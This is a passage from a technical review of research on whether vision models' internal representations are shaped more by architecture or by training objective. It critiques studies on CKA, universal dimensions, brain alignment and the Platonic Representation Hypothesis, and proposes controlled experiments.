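The same-or-different coding also hides which objective or architecture is responsible. A DINO ResNet could be closer to a DINO ViT than to a supervised ResNet, while a supervised ViT is closer to the DINO ViT than to the supervised ResNet. Objective would then matter more for the DINO ResNet and architecture more for the supervised ViT, yet the two factors might appear equally important in the averages.

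Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) applied the regression approach in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They compared 30 representations of images and captions from vision, language and image-text models, which gave 435 pairs. They regressed similarity on 15 features of each pair, including the models' size, depth, width, amount of training data and year of release. Representations tended to be more alike when both models had trained on a lot of data, and when both were recent.

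Many of these features vary together, so Bangachev and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The penalty makes the estimates more stable, but it tends to split an effect between correlated features regardless of which one caused it. Bangachev and colleagues interpret the year effect as a sign that newer models are closer to a shared ground truth, but it could equally reflect training recipes becoming more standardised. Their features also do not distinguish CNNs from Transformers, so the study illustrates the method but does not settle the question about architecture.

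### Why pairs of models are not independent

A regression on 595 pairs has fewer than 595 independent observations, because the pairs come from only 35 models and each model appears in 34 of them. If one checkpoint is unusual because of a bad training run, all 34 of its similarities may be low, but ordinary regression treats them as 34 separate pieces of evidence.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the similarity of two models deviates from the average by $u_i + u_j + e_{ij}$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ belong to the individual models and $e_{ij}$ to the pair, and all three have variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ models, the variance of the average similarity is

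$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(n-1)}$$

For 35 models, this variance is about $0.116\sigma^2$. Treating the 595 pairs as independent would give $3\sigma^2/595$, or about $0.005\sigma^2$, so the true standard error is nearly five times the naive one. The error is usually smaller for a difference between two kinds of pairs, because part of each model's individual effect appears in both averages and cancels.

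Researchers can include $u_i$ and $u_j$ in the regression as random effects, or resample whole models along with all their pairs. Neither method helps if the models are near-copies, like the eight VGGs in Wu and colleagues' sample. Bangachev and colleagues' sample has a related problem, because its 30 representations come from only 24 networks. Six of these are image-text models that each supply one representation for images and one for text.

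### Brain recordings and matched networks

Three studies from 2026 held one factor fixed, and the clearest matched pairs come from *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, by Baghel and colleagues. Ten people viewed photographs while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). For each network, the researchers fitted a regression from its activations to the recordings, then correlated its predictions with the responses to 200 new images. The scores below use all layers of each network:

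| Held fixed | Networks compared | Correlations with EEG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 architecture | Labels and MoCo | 0.670 and 0.673 |
| CLIP objective | ResNet-50 and ViT (class token only) | 0.659 and 0.476 |
| CLIP objective | ResNet-50 and ViT (class token and all patch tokens) | 0.659 and 0.640 |

Baghel and colleagues conclude that architecture matters and the training objective does not, but most of the apparent effect of architecture on the overall score came from which ViT outputs they used. They kept the spatial maps from the ResNet's intermediate layers but took only the ViT's class token, which summarises the whole image in one vector. Keeping the ViT's patch tokens closes about 90% of the gap between the two CLIP networks. They also report that the ViTs' later layers keep predicting brain activity for longer after an image appears, and this difference could still be due to architecture.

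The close match between MoCo and the supervised ResNet-50 is also weak evidence that the objective has no effect on representations. An early block predicted the recordings best in both networks, and supervised and self-supervised ResNets are most alike in their early layers. Two networks can also predict the brain equally well without being similar. If two sets of predictions each correlate at $r$ with the same recordings, their correlation with each other can be as low as $2r^2 - 1$, which is about −0.10 for $r = 0.67$.

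Baghel and colleagues cite a larger study by Conwell and colleagues (2024), which used brain scans instead of EEG and found the opposite. With training matched, CNNs and ViTs predicted the scans about equally well, and the objective and training images mattered more than architecture. The two studies differ in recording method and in how they chose layers, so their measurements could both be right.

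### Shared objective and shared architecture in pathology models

Chanda and Madiraju compared networks with one another directly. For each similarity measure, they calculated how much more alike two models are when they share an objective:

$$\Delta_{\text{obj}} = \text{mean}(s_{ij} \mid \text{same objective}) - \text{mean}(s_{ij} \mid \text{different objective})$$

They calculated $\Delta_{\text{arch}}$ in the same way for architecture families. The analysis used six image encoders, two collections of tissue slides (CPTAC and TCGA), three magnifications and seven similarity measures. The objective effect was positive in all 42 combinations and averaged 0.076. The architecture effect averaged 0.051 and was negative in seven combinations. For linear CKA, the results were:

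| Slides and magnification | Same objective | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CPTAC, 5× | 0.098 | 0.092 |
| CPTAC, 10× | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| CPTAC, 20× | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| TCGA, 5× | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| TCGA, 10× | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| TCGA, 20× | 0.080 | −0.014 |

This favours the objective, but the evidence is weaker than 42 positive results would normally be, because they all come from the same six encoders. These form only 15 pairs, four of which share an objective. Five of the other 11 pairs include the ResNet-50, which is the only supervised model and the only pure CNN. Chanda and Madiraju acknowledge that this partly confounds the two effects. The ResNet-50 is also the only encoder trained on ordinary photographs instead of tissue images. If that makes it an outlier, it would raise both $\Delta_{\text{obj}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{arch}}$, which may be why they are almost equal on the CPTAC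 slides.

Chanda and Madiraju also compared a separate group of four encoders that they class as self-supervised. Two of these, Virchow and Virchow2, are ViTs of the same type and size, yet they were less alike than the other pairs in the group, by 0.216 on the CPTAC slides and 0.197 on the TCGA slides (linear CKA). This is a good counterexample to the idea that sharing an architecture is enough to make models similar. It can't be used to estimate the effect of architecture, because it is a single pair and Virchow2 was also trained on about twice as many slides, with a modified loss and four extra tokens.

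Chanda and Madiraju cite an earlier comparison of six pathology models, which found no consistent evidence that models with the same training paradigm are more alike. The conflict may come from the choice of models, since one or two encoders can change the result in samples this small.

### Three architectures trained from scratch

Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) avoided the problems of public checkpoints by training their own networks for *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*. They compared a CNN, a ViT and a Fourier neural operator, which applies its learned weights to the frequencies in an image, so each layer can combine information from the whole image. A fully connected network served as a baseline. All four had between 2.74 and 2.79 million parameters and the same objective, which was to compress an image into 16 numbers, reconstruct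 it from them, and predict when in a sequence it was taken. They trained each type of network four times, each time with different starting weights and a different split of the data.

The images showed either colonies of human stem cells or simulated tumours. All the networks reconstructed them about equally well. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each network's representations to distinguish healthy colonies from ones with abnormal chromosomes. Balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) was 0.64 for the CNN and 0.69 for the Fourier network, a difference well within the spread between runs. Yet the two networks seemed to rely on different features. Maps of the image regions that most affected reconstruction were speckled for the CNN and broad for the Fourier network. Changing the most informative components of the representation mostly altered fine, intermixed patterns in the CNN's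 reconstructions and large radial structures in the Fourier network's.

The data, loss and number of parameters were all matched, so this is better evidence of a separate effect of architecture than a comparison of public checkpoints would be. But Evarts and colleagues judged the differences by eye instead of calculating similarities between the networks, so they can't say whether two CNNs with different starting weights were more alike than a CNN and a Fourier network.

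The ViT results are less informative. The ViT had only one Transformer block, compared with four convolutional layers in the CNN, and it learned from several thousand images without pretraining. Its balanced accuracy on the stem-cell images averaged 0.53 and varied widely between runs. Evarts and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the small datasets. The study also used only one objective, so it can't show whether architecture matters more than the objective or whether the two interact.

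### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine the strengths of these studies by training networks from scratch, repeating each run, and comparing the resulting networks directly. It would cross four architectures of similar size (ResNet-50, ViT-Small, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T) with three objectives (classification, DINO and masked reconstruction). Training each of the 12 combinations with five random seeds would give 60 networks. Multiple seeds are essential for measuring how similar two networks are when only the seed differs.

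All the networks should train on ImageNet-1k for the same number of passes, with the same optimiser and, as far as the objectives allow, the same augmentations. A learning rate that suits a ResNet may be poor for a ViT, so no single recipe is neutral. The researchers could give each combination of architecture and objective an equal, limited budget for tuning the learning rate, then repeat part of the experiment with a second recipe. If architecture had the larger effect under one recipe and objective had the larger effect under the other, the experiment would not show that either is more important in general.

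Masked reconstruction needs some adaptation because MAE's encoder skips the hidden patches, but an ordinary convolution needs a value at every position in the image. Replacing hidden patches with a learned placeholder would work for all four architectures. Comparing the resulting ViT with a few standard MAE runs would show whether this change alters its representation.

The researchers should choose the similarity measures and probe images before seeing any results, and average over all positions in every network, including the ViTs, which should also classify from that average. They should compare several late layers as well as the final one, because distance from the loss differs between objectives. For each of the 12 combinations, they could then calculate

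$$\delta = \text{mean}(s \mid \text{same architecture, different objective}) - \text{mean}(s \mid \text{same objective, different architecture})$$

using only pairs that include a network from that combination. A positive $\delta$ would mean that architecture matters more there, and a negative one that the objective does. If the sign varied across the 12 combinations, the question of which matters more would have no general answer. Clustering the networks without labels would be a separate step, with the null tests that the published surveys lack.

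The masked ConvNeXts would test why MAE grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin in Wu and colleagues' tree. If masked reconstruction and modernised architectures lead to related solutions, a masked ViT should be closer to supervised ConvNeXts than a supervised ViT is, even when all of them share a recipe, and a masked ResNet-50 should be closer than a supervised ResNet-50. Masked ConvNeXts, which have both properties, should fall well inside the group.

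The original grouping may instead have come from differences in training recipe or from the small number of MAE models. In that case, the masked ViTs should separate from the supervised hybrids in the new experiment, which would include many more models similar to them. The masked ConvNeXts would then group with the masked ViTs if masked training affects representations more than architecture does, and with the supervised ConvNeXts if it affects them less. An easier preliminary test would be to add public ConvNeXt V2 checkpoints trained by masked reconstruction to the existing survey, though their extra normalisation step makes them an inexact match for the original ConvNeXts.

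The full experiment is feasible but needs a lot of computing time. If every run took as long as training the original small DINO Transformer, 60 runs would occupy two eight-processor servers for 180 days, or twenty such servers for 18 days. A smaller version with only ResNet-50 and ViT-Small, each trained with labels and with DINO, would need 20 runs. It would show whether a DINO ResNet is closer to a supervised ResNet or to a DINO ViT, and whether the answer holds across seeds.

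## What representations share across families

The surveys gave each pair of models a single similarity score. This score does not show which parts of two representations agree, or whether the same parts agree in every pair. To find out, two groups of researchers split representations into separate dimensions and checked how often each one recurs in other models. Both found that some dimensions recur across architectures and objectives, but many do not.

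### Splitting 162 models into dimensions

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues analysed 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 Transformers. Some were trained with labels, some without, and some on captioned images. The probe images were 22,248 photographs from the THINGS database, 12 for each of its 1,854 kinds of object.

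For each model, the researchers computed the similarity of every two images from their penultimate-layer activations $z_i$ and $z_j$:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_i - z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$, set separately for each model, controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then searched for a matrix $W$, with a row for each image and 50 columns, that reproduces these similarities as closely as possible:

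$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each column is a dimension, and its entries (loadings) show how strongly each image belongs to it. Because loadings can't be negative, dimensions can add to the similarity of two images but never cancel each other out. As a result, each dimension tends to group images that have something in common.

Suppose the images are a brown dog, a white dog and a brown mug. One model might represent them with three dimensions (dog, brown and mug), giving the rows (0.8, 0.6, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The similarity is then 0.8 between the two dogs, 0.36 between the two brown things, and 0 between the white dog and the mug. A model that ignores colour might need only two dimensions (dog and mug), with the rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its dog column, (1, 1, 0), closely matches the first model's dog column, (0.8, 1, 0), but it has no good match for the first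 model's brown column.

Mahner and colleagues measured the match between two columns by their squared cosine, which is 0.99 for the two dog columns. For every pair of models, an algorithm paired each of one model's 50 dimensions with a different dimension of the other's to maximize the total match. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 models. Two non-negative columns always match to some extent, so the researchers corrected for the match that remains after shuffling the images.

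The universality scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Repeated runs on the same model gave a median ceiling of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the achievable score, which makes universality a matter of degree. The scores seem stable, since the ranking of models by average universality was similar with photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (a correlation of 0.81) and with random samples of 32 models (0.97).

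### What the recurring dimensions contain

To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 images with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 dimensions. The raters judged whether the images shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. They found neither in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the images shared an object or concept, with or without a shared appearance.

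THINGS groups its photographs by kind of object, which provides a check that does not depend on raters. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variance in loadings was between kinds of object, and the rest was between photographs of the same kind. In the least universal tenth, only about 29% was between kinds. Random loadings would give about 8%, so even the least universal dimensions contain some information about the kind of object.

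Model-specific dimensions, however, contribute about as much as universal ones to the similarities that measures such as RSA and CKA compare. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the similarity matrix. Across all dimensions, this loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01.

It is less clear what the model-specific dimensions represent. People could not interpret most of them, but the networks may still use them. The method assumes that features add up without cancelling, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover features a network stores in overlapping directions. Some uninterpretable dimensions could be mixtures of features that another method would separate, and a few of those features might be shared.

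### Architecture, task and universality

Mahner and colleagues then averaged the 50 scores of each model and compared groups of models that differ mainly in one respect:

| Held roughly constant | Compared | Models | Effect size | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k classification | CNNs, Transformers, MLP-Mixers, hybrids | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, Taskonomy images | Semantic, 3D, geometric and 2D tasks | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
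| ResNet-50, ImageNet, no labels | Contrastive and other methods | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| ViT, one set of captioned photographs | SimCLR, CLIP, and the two combined | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Architecture | ImageNet-1k and the larger ImageNet-21k | 12 | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

Here ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that the grouping explains, and $g$ is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations.

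Architecture had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that it has none. The 95% interval for ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so architecture could explain more than a quarter of the variation. The p-value is 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons, but about 0.065 without it. The categories are also imperfect. The CNN group, for example, includes gMLP, a patch model that Hwang and colleagues found clustered with plain ViTs.

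The training task had a clear effect on universality among the Taskonomy networks, which are ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on 2D tasks such as removing noise had the fewest. But universality is relative to the other models in the sample, and many of the 162 models are object classifiers. A network trained to classify will naturally have more in common with them than one trained to remove noise. All the Taskonomy groups also had low universality scores, averaging from 0.05 to 0.12.

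Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, which is reasonable because universal dimensions appear in models of every type. But two of the non-significant comparisons have large estimated effects and involve only nine or ten models, so the training objective may matter more than the p-values indicate.

### Shared dimensions and the human brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had earlier used a different method on more than 200,000 dimensions. They kept only each feature's maximum over all positions in the image, then took the principal components of layers throughout each network. They used linear regression to predict each component from all the sampled layers of another network. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across the other networks in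 the set.

They scored similarity to the brain the same way, but predicted each component from fMRI brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs.

| Set of networks | What differs | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s | Random starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
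| 9 ResNet-50s | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions were idiosyncratic, even among networks that differed only in their starting weights. A small group were highly universal, and in trained networks these dimensions were also the easiest to predict from brain activity. Very few dimensions were similar to the brain but specific to certain networks. The correlations between universality and brain similarity fell by roughly 40% to 50% after controlling for each component's rank by variance, because universal dimensions tend to have high variance.

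Untrained networks also shared dimensions, so agreement alone does not show that networks have learned the same thing. Natural images have regular patterns of light and dark, and random filters respond to these in similar ways. The dimensions that untrained networks shared were much less similar to the brain than those that trained networks shared. In the penultimate layer, the untrained networks' dimensions mostly tracked coarse changes in brightness, while those of trained networks grouped images into people, animals, food and sports.

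Chen and Bonner also reduced each trained network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and compared it with the brain using RSA. The scores did not fall, and on average rose slightly, which shows that conventional comparisons with the brain depend on a small part of each network's representation. The remaining dimensions may still carry meaningful information, because RSA gives most weight to high-variance directions and could miss smaller differences.

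Mahner and colleagues also found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (0.76). The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of these choices, a modest improvement over 37% for the other half and 33% by chance.

The two studies seem to disagree on whether universal dimensions are also the largest, probably because they examined different ranges of dimensions. Chen and Bonner kept every principal component, including thousands with very little variance, which are unlikely to recur in other models. Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per model, all of which help explain the main similarities among images. Within that smaller set, a dimension's size does not predict how universal it is.

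Chen and Bonner's method also uses a looser standard, counting a dimension as shared if any linear combination of features from the other network's layers can predict it, even if that network gives it little weight. This is consistent with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which linear predictivity separated families only weakly. Pooling over positions also removes spatial information, which ViTs and ResNets handle differently. When Chen and Bonner replaced regression with one-to-one matching, the same dimensions tended to score highly, so the regression's flexibility does not explain which dimensions recur.

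### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave because, on this view, images and text are like different shadows of the same world.

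Their main evidence within vision comes from 78 models, which they grouped by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could solve. They measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours, the average share of each image's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another, while weak models varied more.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to learn the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which further narrows the possible representations.

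They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Consider a contrastive learner that tries to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P(x_a \mid x_b)$ is the probability of observing $x_a$ near $x_b$, and $c$ is a constant. If leashes appear in 1% of all scenes but 10% of scenes near a dog, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the representation places leashes and dogs close together. Any two learners of this kind end up with the same similarities, whether they learn from images or text. But the proof requires that each observation preserves all the information about the underlying event, and it doesn't cover classifiers or masked autoencoders.

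The hypothesis predicts that differences between model families will fade as models become larger and more capable. Clusters among models trained on ImageNet-1k would not contradict it, since these models are small by current standards and learned from a narrow set of images. The results of Mahner and colleagues fit less well, because a model's average universality was unrelated to its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Huh and colleagues used a broader test of ability and measured similarity by nearest neighbours, so both results may be right. But together they suggest that better models need not have more in common in every respect.

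### Local neighbourhoods and global geometry

Most of the debate since then has been about whether vision models converge with language models. Huh and colleagues compared the two using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

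Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated this comparison with their correction for width and for the number of layers compared. They calculated how strongly similarity increases with the ability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

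The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. It was proposed as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two representations with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours.

Later papers dispute which kinds of structure models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. It connects the items in each representation with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects them all. The trees of vision and language models overlapped more as models grew, much as their neighbourhoods did. About 95% of the overlap disappeared when the shared links also had to have closely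 matching lengths in both models.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this tree measure adds little, because every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the overlap. They also question the correction by Gröger, Wen and Brbić. The CKA expected by chance is higher for layers that use more dimensions, so correcting the best score over all layers can subtract more from larger models. In one family of language models, this turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. With the layers fixed in advance and the data processing of Huh and colleagues, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether global geometry also converges therefore remains open.

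In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the local agreement is very detailed. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because the collection has nothing closer. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

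Agreement between models that process the same type of data held up much better. For pairs such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, or two sizes of a language model, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. On ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues found an RSA of about 0.95 between vision models of the same family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. These similarities are strong, so the main criticisms of the Platonic hypothesis do not apply to vision models in the same way. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 are successive versions of one method, so 0.82 is a poor guide to the similarity between, say, a supervised CNN and a masked Transformer.

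### Why shared dimensions and family clusters can coexist

Clustering depends on relative similarity, so models can share much of their representations and still form clear clusters. Suppose there are two large families of equal size, and every model has 50 equally important, uncorrelated dimensions. Each model shares 25 dimensions with all other models and 15 only with its own family, and the remaining 10 are unique to it. Linear CKA would then be 40/50, or 0.8, within each family and 25/50, or 0.5, between them. Any reasonable clustering algorithm would separate the families perfectly, even though all the models have half their dimensions in common.

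Average universality would not reveal this difference. The 25 shared dimensions would each score 1, the 15 family dimensions about 0.5 and the ten unique ones 0, so both families would average 0.65. A comparison like the one Mahner and colleagues made would find no effect of architecture, because it tests whether one architecture's dimensions are more universal on average than another's, not whether the architectures have the same dimensions.

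A dimension could also be specific to CNNs and still have a high score. The sample has 99 convolutional networks, so a dimension found in all of them and in no other model would match 98 of the other 161 models. If every match reached the ceiling of 0.84, its universality would be 0.51, close to the highest score in the study. The top dimensions are unlikely to all be of this kind, because Transformers would then have much lower averages than CNNs. But some could be, and they can't be identified from the score alone.

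Family differences may therefore lie largely in the dimensions with low or middling scores, which contribute as much to each model's geometry as the universal ones. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 models, so other researchers could test this without running any networks. They could score each dimension separately against CNNs and against Transformers, then cluster the models twice, once using only the more universal half of the dimensions and once using only the other half. If the families separated only in the less universal half, that would explain how models can share dimensions and still cluster by family.

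Models can also share the same relations among images and differ in how they scale the distances. Shi and colleagues proved this for two contrastive objectives in a simplified setting. With enough data, one objective gives squared distances $D$ and the other gives

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

where $t$ is a constant. If $t$ is 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so both models agree on every nearest neighbour, but the largest is now only 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times. CKA between the two models therefore stays below 1 however much data they train on, while two models with the same objective approach a CKA of 1. In this setting, CKA would cluster the models by objective even though they had learned the same relations. Shi and colleagues found that trained networks outside the simplified setting contradict several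 of their predictions, so it is unclear how much of the clustering in real surveys this explains.

### Common images and human categories

Models may also agree because they were trained on similar images. Most of the networks in these studies were trained on ImageNet or photographs from the web. Chen and Bonner acknowledge that their networks shared a "visual diet". In a preliminary analysis, they compared networks with the same architecture trained on different types of image, including objects, faces and places, and still found strongly shared dimensions. This suggests that some dimensions reflect properties of natural images in general.

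Training images make some difference. Among four networks that Mahner and colleagues compared, the one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects reached 0.102 to 0.106. Seven CLIP models trained on different collections had unusually similar levels of universality, but those collections all consist of captioned web images, so they may not differ much in content. The lack of a difference between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k may also reflect similar content, because both contain photographs that people collected by category.

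Human categories still influence networks trained without labels. ImageNet's creators searched for pictures of named things. A self-supervised network trained on ImageNet never receives the names, but it learns from images that people selected and framed to match them.

The probe images may favour agreement on categories too. THINGS contains 12 photographs of each kind of object, so the easiest way to group its images is by kind. Any network that can tell objects apart will probably have dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. The check with cluttered scenes also used everyday objects, so it does not rule this out. Bangachev and colleagues argue more generally that a representation depends on both the model and the data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. For example, de Paolis and colleagues found a gap between synthetic textures and photographs of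 objects.

The choice of models introduces another bias. Mahner et al. and Huh et al. both point out that developers mostly build networks for tasks people find useful. Recurring dimensions may therefore show what vision models built for human purposes have in common, and networks built for other purposes might share much less.

The match with biological vision is some evidence against a purely human explanation, because macaques do not learn ImageNet's categories. The link between universality and the macaque recordings remained after Mahner and colleagues controlled for how strongly each model groups images by kind of object. But the monkeys viewed the same type of object photographs as the models, so the probe images may still have contributed to the match.

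These alternatives matter most for the claim that models converge on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes this claim from a weaker one, that models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. It argues that the stronger claim needs a criterion for what a representation is about, and that spurious correlations could produce some of the reported alignment. Agreement among networks trained on similar photographs supports at most the weaker claim.

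A better test would vary the images and the categories independently. Researchers could train the same architectures on ordinary photographs, on video from a camera not aimed at particular objects, and on satellite images, then probe each network with objects, textures and scenes. Dimensions that recurred across all three training sets would be hard to attribute to human framing. If the semantic dimensions recurred only among the networks trained on ordinary photographs, how people select and frame pictures would be the more likely explanation.

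## What clusters can show about computational principles

Models of the same family tend to have similar representations, but models of different families also have a lot in common. Researchers have treated both findings as evidence of how vision models compute. For clusters, the argument is:

1. Models in the same family are more alike than models in different families.
2. The best explanation is that members of a family share a way of computing.
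3. The cluster therefore reveals a principle that organises how these models process images.

Self-supervised ResNets and ViTs grouped together in Wu and colleagues' survey, which they suggest is because self-supervised objectives "may induce shared computational strategies" that outweigh differences in architecture. The surveys support the claim that models within several families have similar representations, at least by some measures. It is much less certain that shared computation best explains this similarity, partly because "computational strategy" can mean several things.

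Neuroscientists often follow David Marr in describing a system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the parts that carry out the procedure. A ResNet and a ViT both trained with DINO solve the same problem, because they have the same loss. Their parts differ, because one uses convolution and the other attention. Both facts are known without a cluster analysis, but it remains open whether the two networks use the same procedure, with the same intermediate steps. Similarity at the penultimate layer is weak evidence that they do. Grigg and colleagues, for example, found that supervised and SimCLR-trained ResNets had similar representations in their middle layers even though their blocks computed quite different corrections.

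### Reading both difference and convergence as a principle

Researchers also often infer a common principle when models of different families turn out to be alike. Chen and Bonner, for example, attribute the similarities between artificial and biological vision mainly to a core of representations that diverse systems all learn. Wu and colleagues treat the geometry that separates families as a sign of family-specific strategies, and suggest that the linear content families share may reflect more universal solutions.

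If separation counts as evidence of a family principle and overlap counts as evidence of a universal one, every possible result supports some principle. The similarity scores can then show only how many models the principle covers, not whether there is one. For the scores to be evidence of a principle, similar representations would have to be clearly more likely when networks compute in the same way than when they don't. That evidence is weaker when networks that compute differently score as similar, or when networks that compute alike score as different.

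Wu and colleagues' brain data show that representations can separate without coming from different kinds of computation. They measured how well their method separated ten regions of the visual cortex in scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The fused $d'$ was 21.45, compared with 12.42 for the model families. The regions more likely represent different stages of processing than different kinds of computation, because if $d'$ measured differences in kind, regions of one visual system would differ more than a CNN and a Transformer do. CKA can likewise distinguish the layers of a single ResNet, although every block performs the same type of operation.

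### Recovering a known network

Neuroscientists make a similar inference when they compare networks with brains. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) describes how researchers usually score a varied collection of models against brain recordings, then treat correlations between the scores and the models' architecture, objective or training data as hints about biological constraints. But they can't check these hints, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain computes.

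Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) made the answer checkable in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with a network they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target network as it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They compared the recordings with six candidates: three CNNs (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a ViT and an MLP-Mixer. One candidate always had the target's architecture but different starting weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the weights were identical. The recordings contained no noise, so the conditions were much better than in a real experiment.

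CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though some of the wrong candidates came close. Linear regression, the method behind linear predictivity, was less reliable. It ranked the right architecture first for most layers, but ranked a wrong one first for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, the best match was CORnet-S, so a researcher who saw only those scores would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

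How far the right architecture stood out also depended on the images. Han and colleagues measured this with an index that has the same form as the contrastive ratio. The index was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for textures and noise, and it increased with depth. But the texture set had only 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the others, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

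These tests always included a candidate with exactly the right architecture. A second experiment is closer to the question about families, because it tested whether scores reveal the type of architecture when no candidate matches exactly. Han and colleagues compared 12 CNNs and 14 Transformers with three targets. The table counts the target layers where the average scores of the two types did not differ significantly:

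| Target | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 1 layer | 3 layers |
| ResNet34 | 7 layers | 6 layers |
| ViT-L/16 | 7 layers | 1 layer |

Individual scores varied so much that a few badly chosen candidates could point to the wrong type. The averages did differ in the other layers, so Han and colleagues' conclusion that motifs such as convolution and attention do not play a significant role in the score is too strong. Six of the 14 Transformers were Swin, Twins or Visformer models, which use design features from CNNs, so plain ViTs alone might have overlapped less. Han and colleagues also scored each candidate at its best-matching layer, which gives every model several chances to look similar.

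Wu and colleagues' clear separation of supervised CNNs from supervised ViTs is compatible with this. They knew each model's family and compared whole groups, while Han and colleagues tried to infer the architecture of one target from its similarity to others. Families can therefore differ detectably on average even if the similarity scores don't reliably reveal the operations inside a particular network.

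### Small differences in brain prediction

With real brain recordings, the differences between architectures are often very small. Han and colleagues scored 11 convolutional networks and four ViTs on how well they predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.021 in area V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferior temporal cortex. The exception was V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, where networks with a first stage designed to imitate V1 did significantly better.

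AlexNet predicted brain activity about as well as it predicted the activity of another AlexNet with different starting weights. Linear regression may therefore be near the limit of its ability to identify the brain's architecture. A high score also doesn't show that a model's operations are biologically plausible. Han and colleagues cite a study in which the best model of responses to faces used operations that neurons and synapses have no apparent way to carry out.

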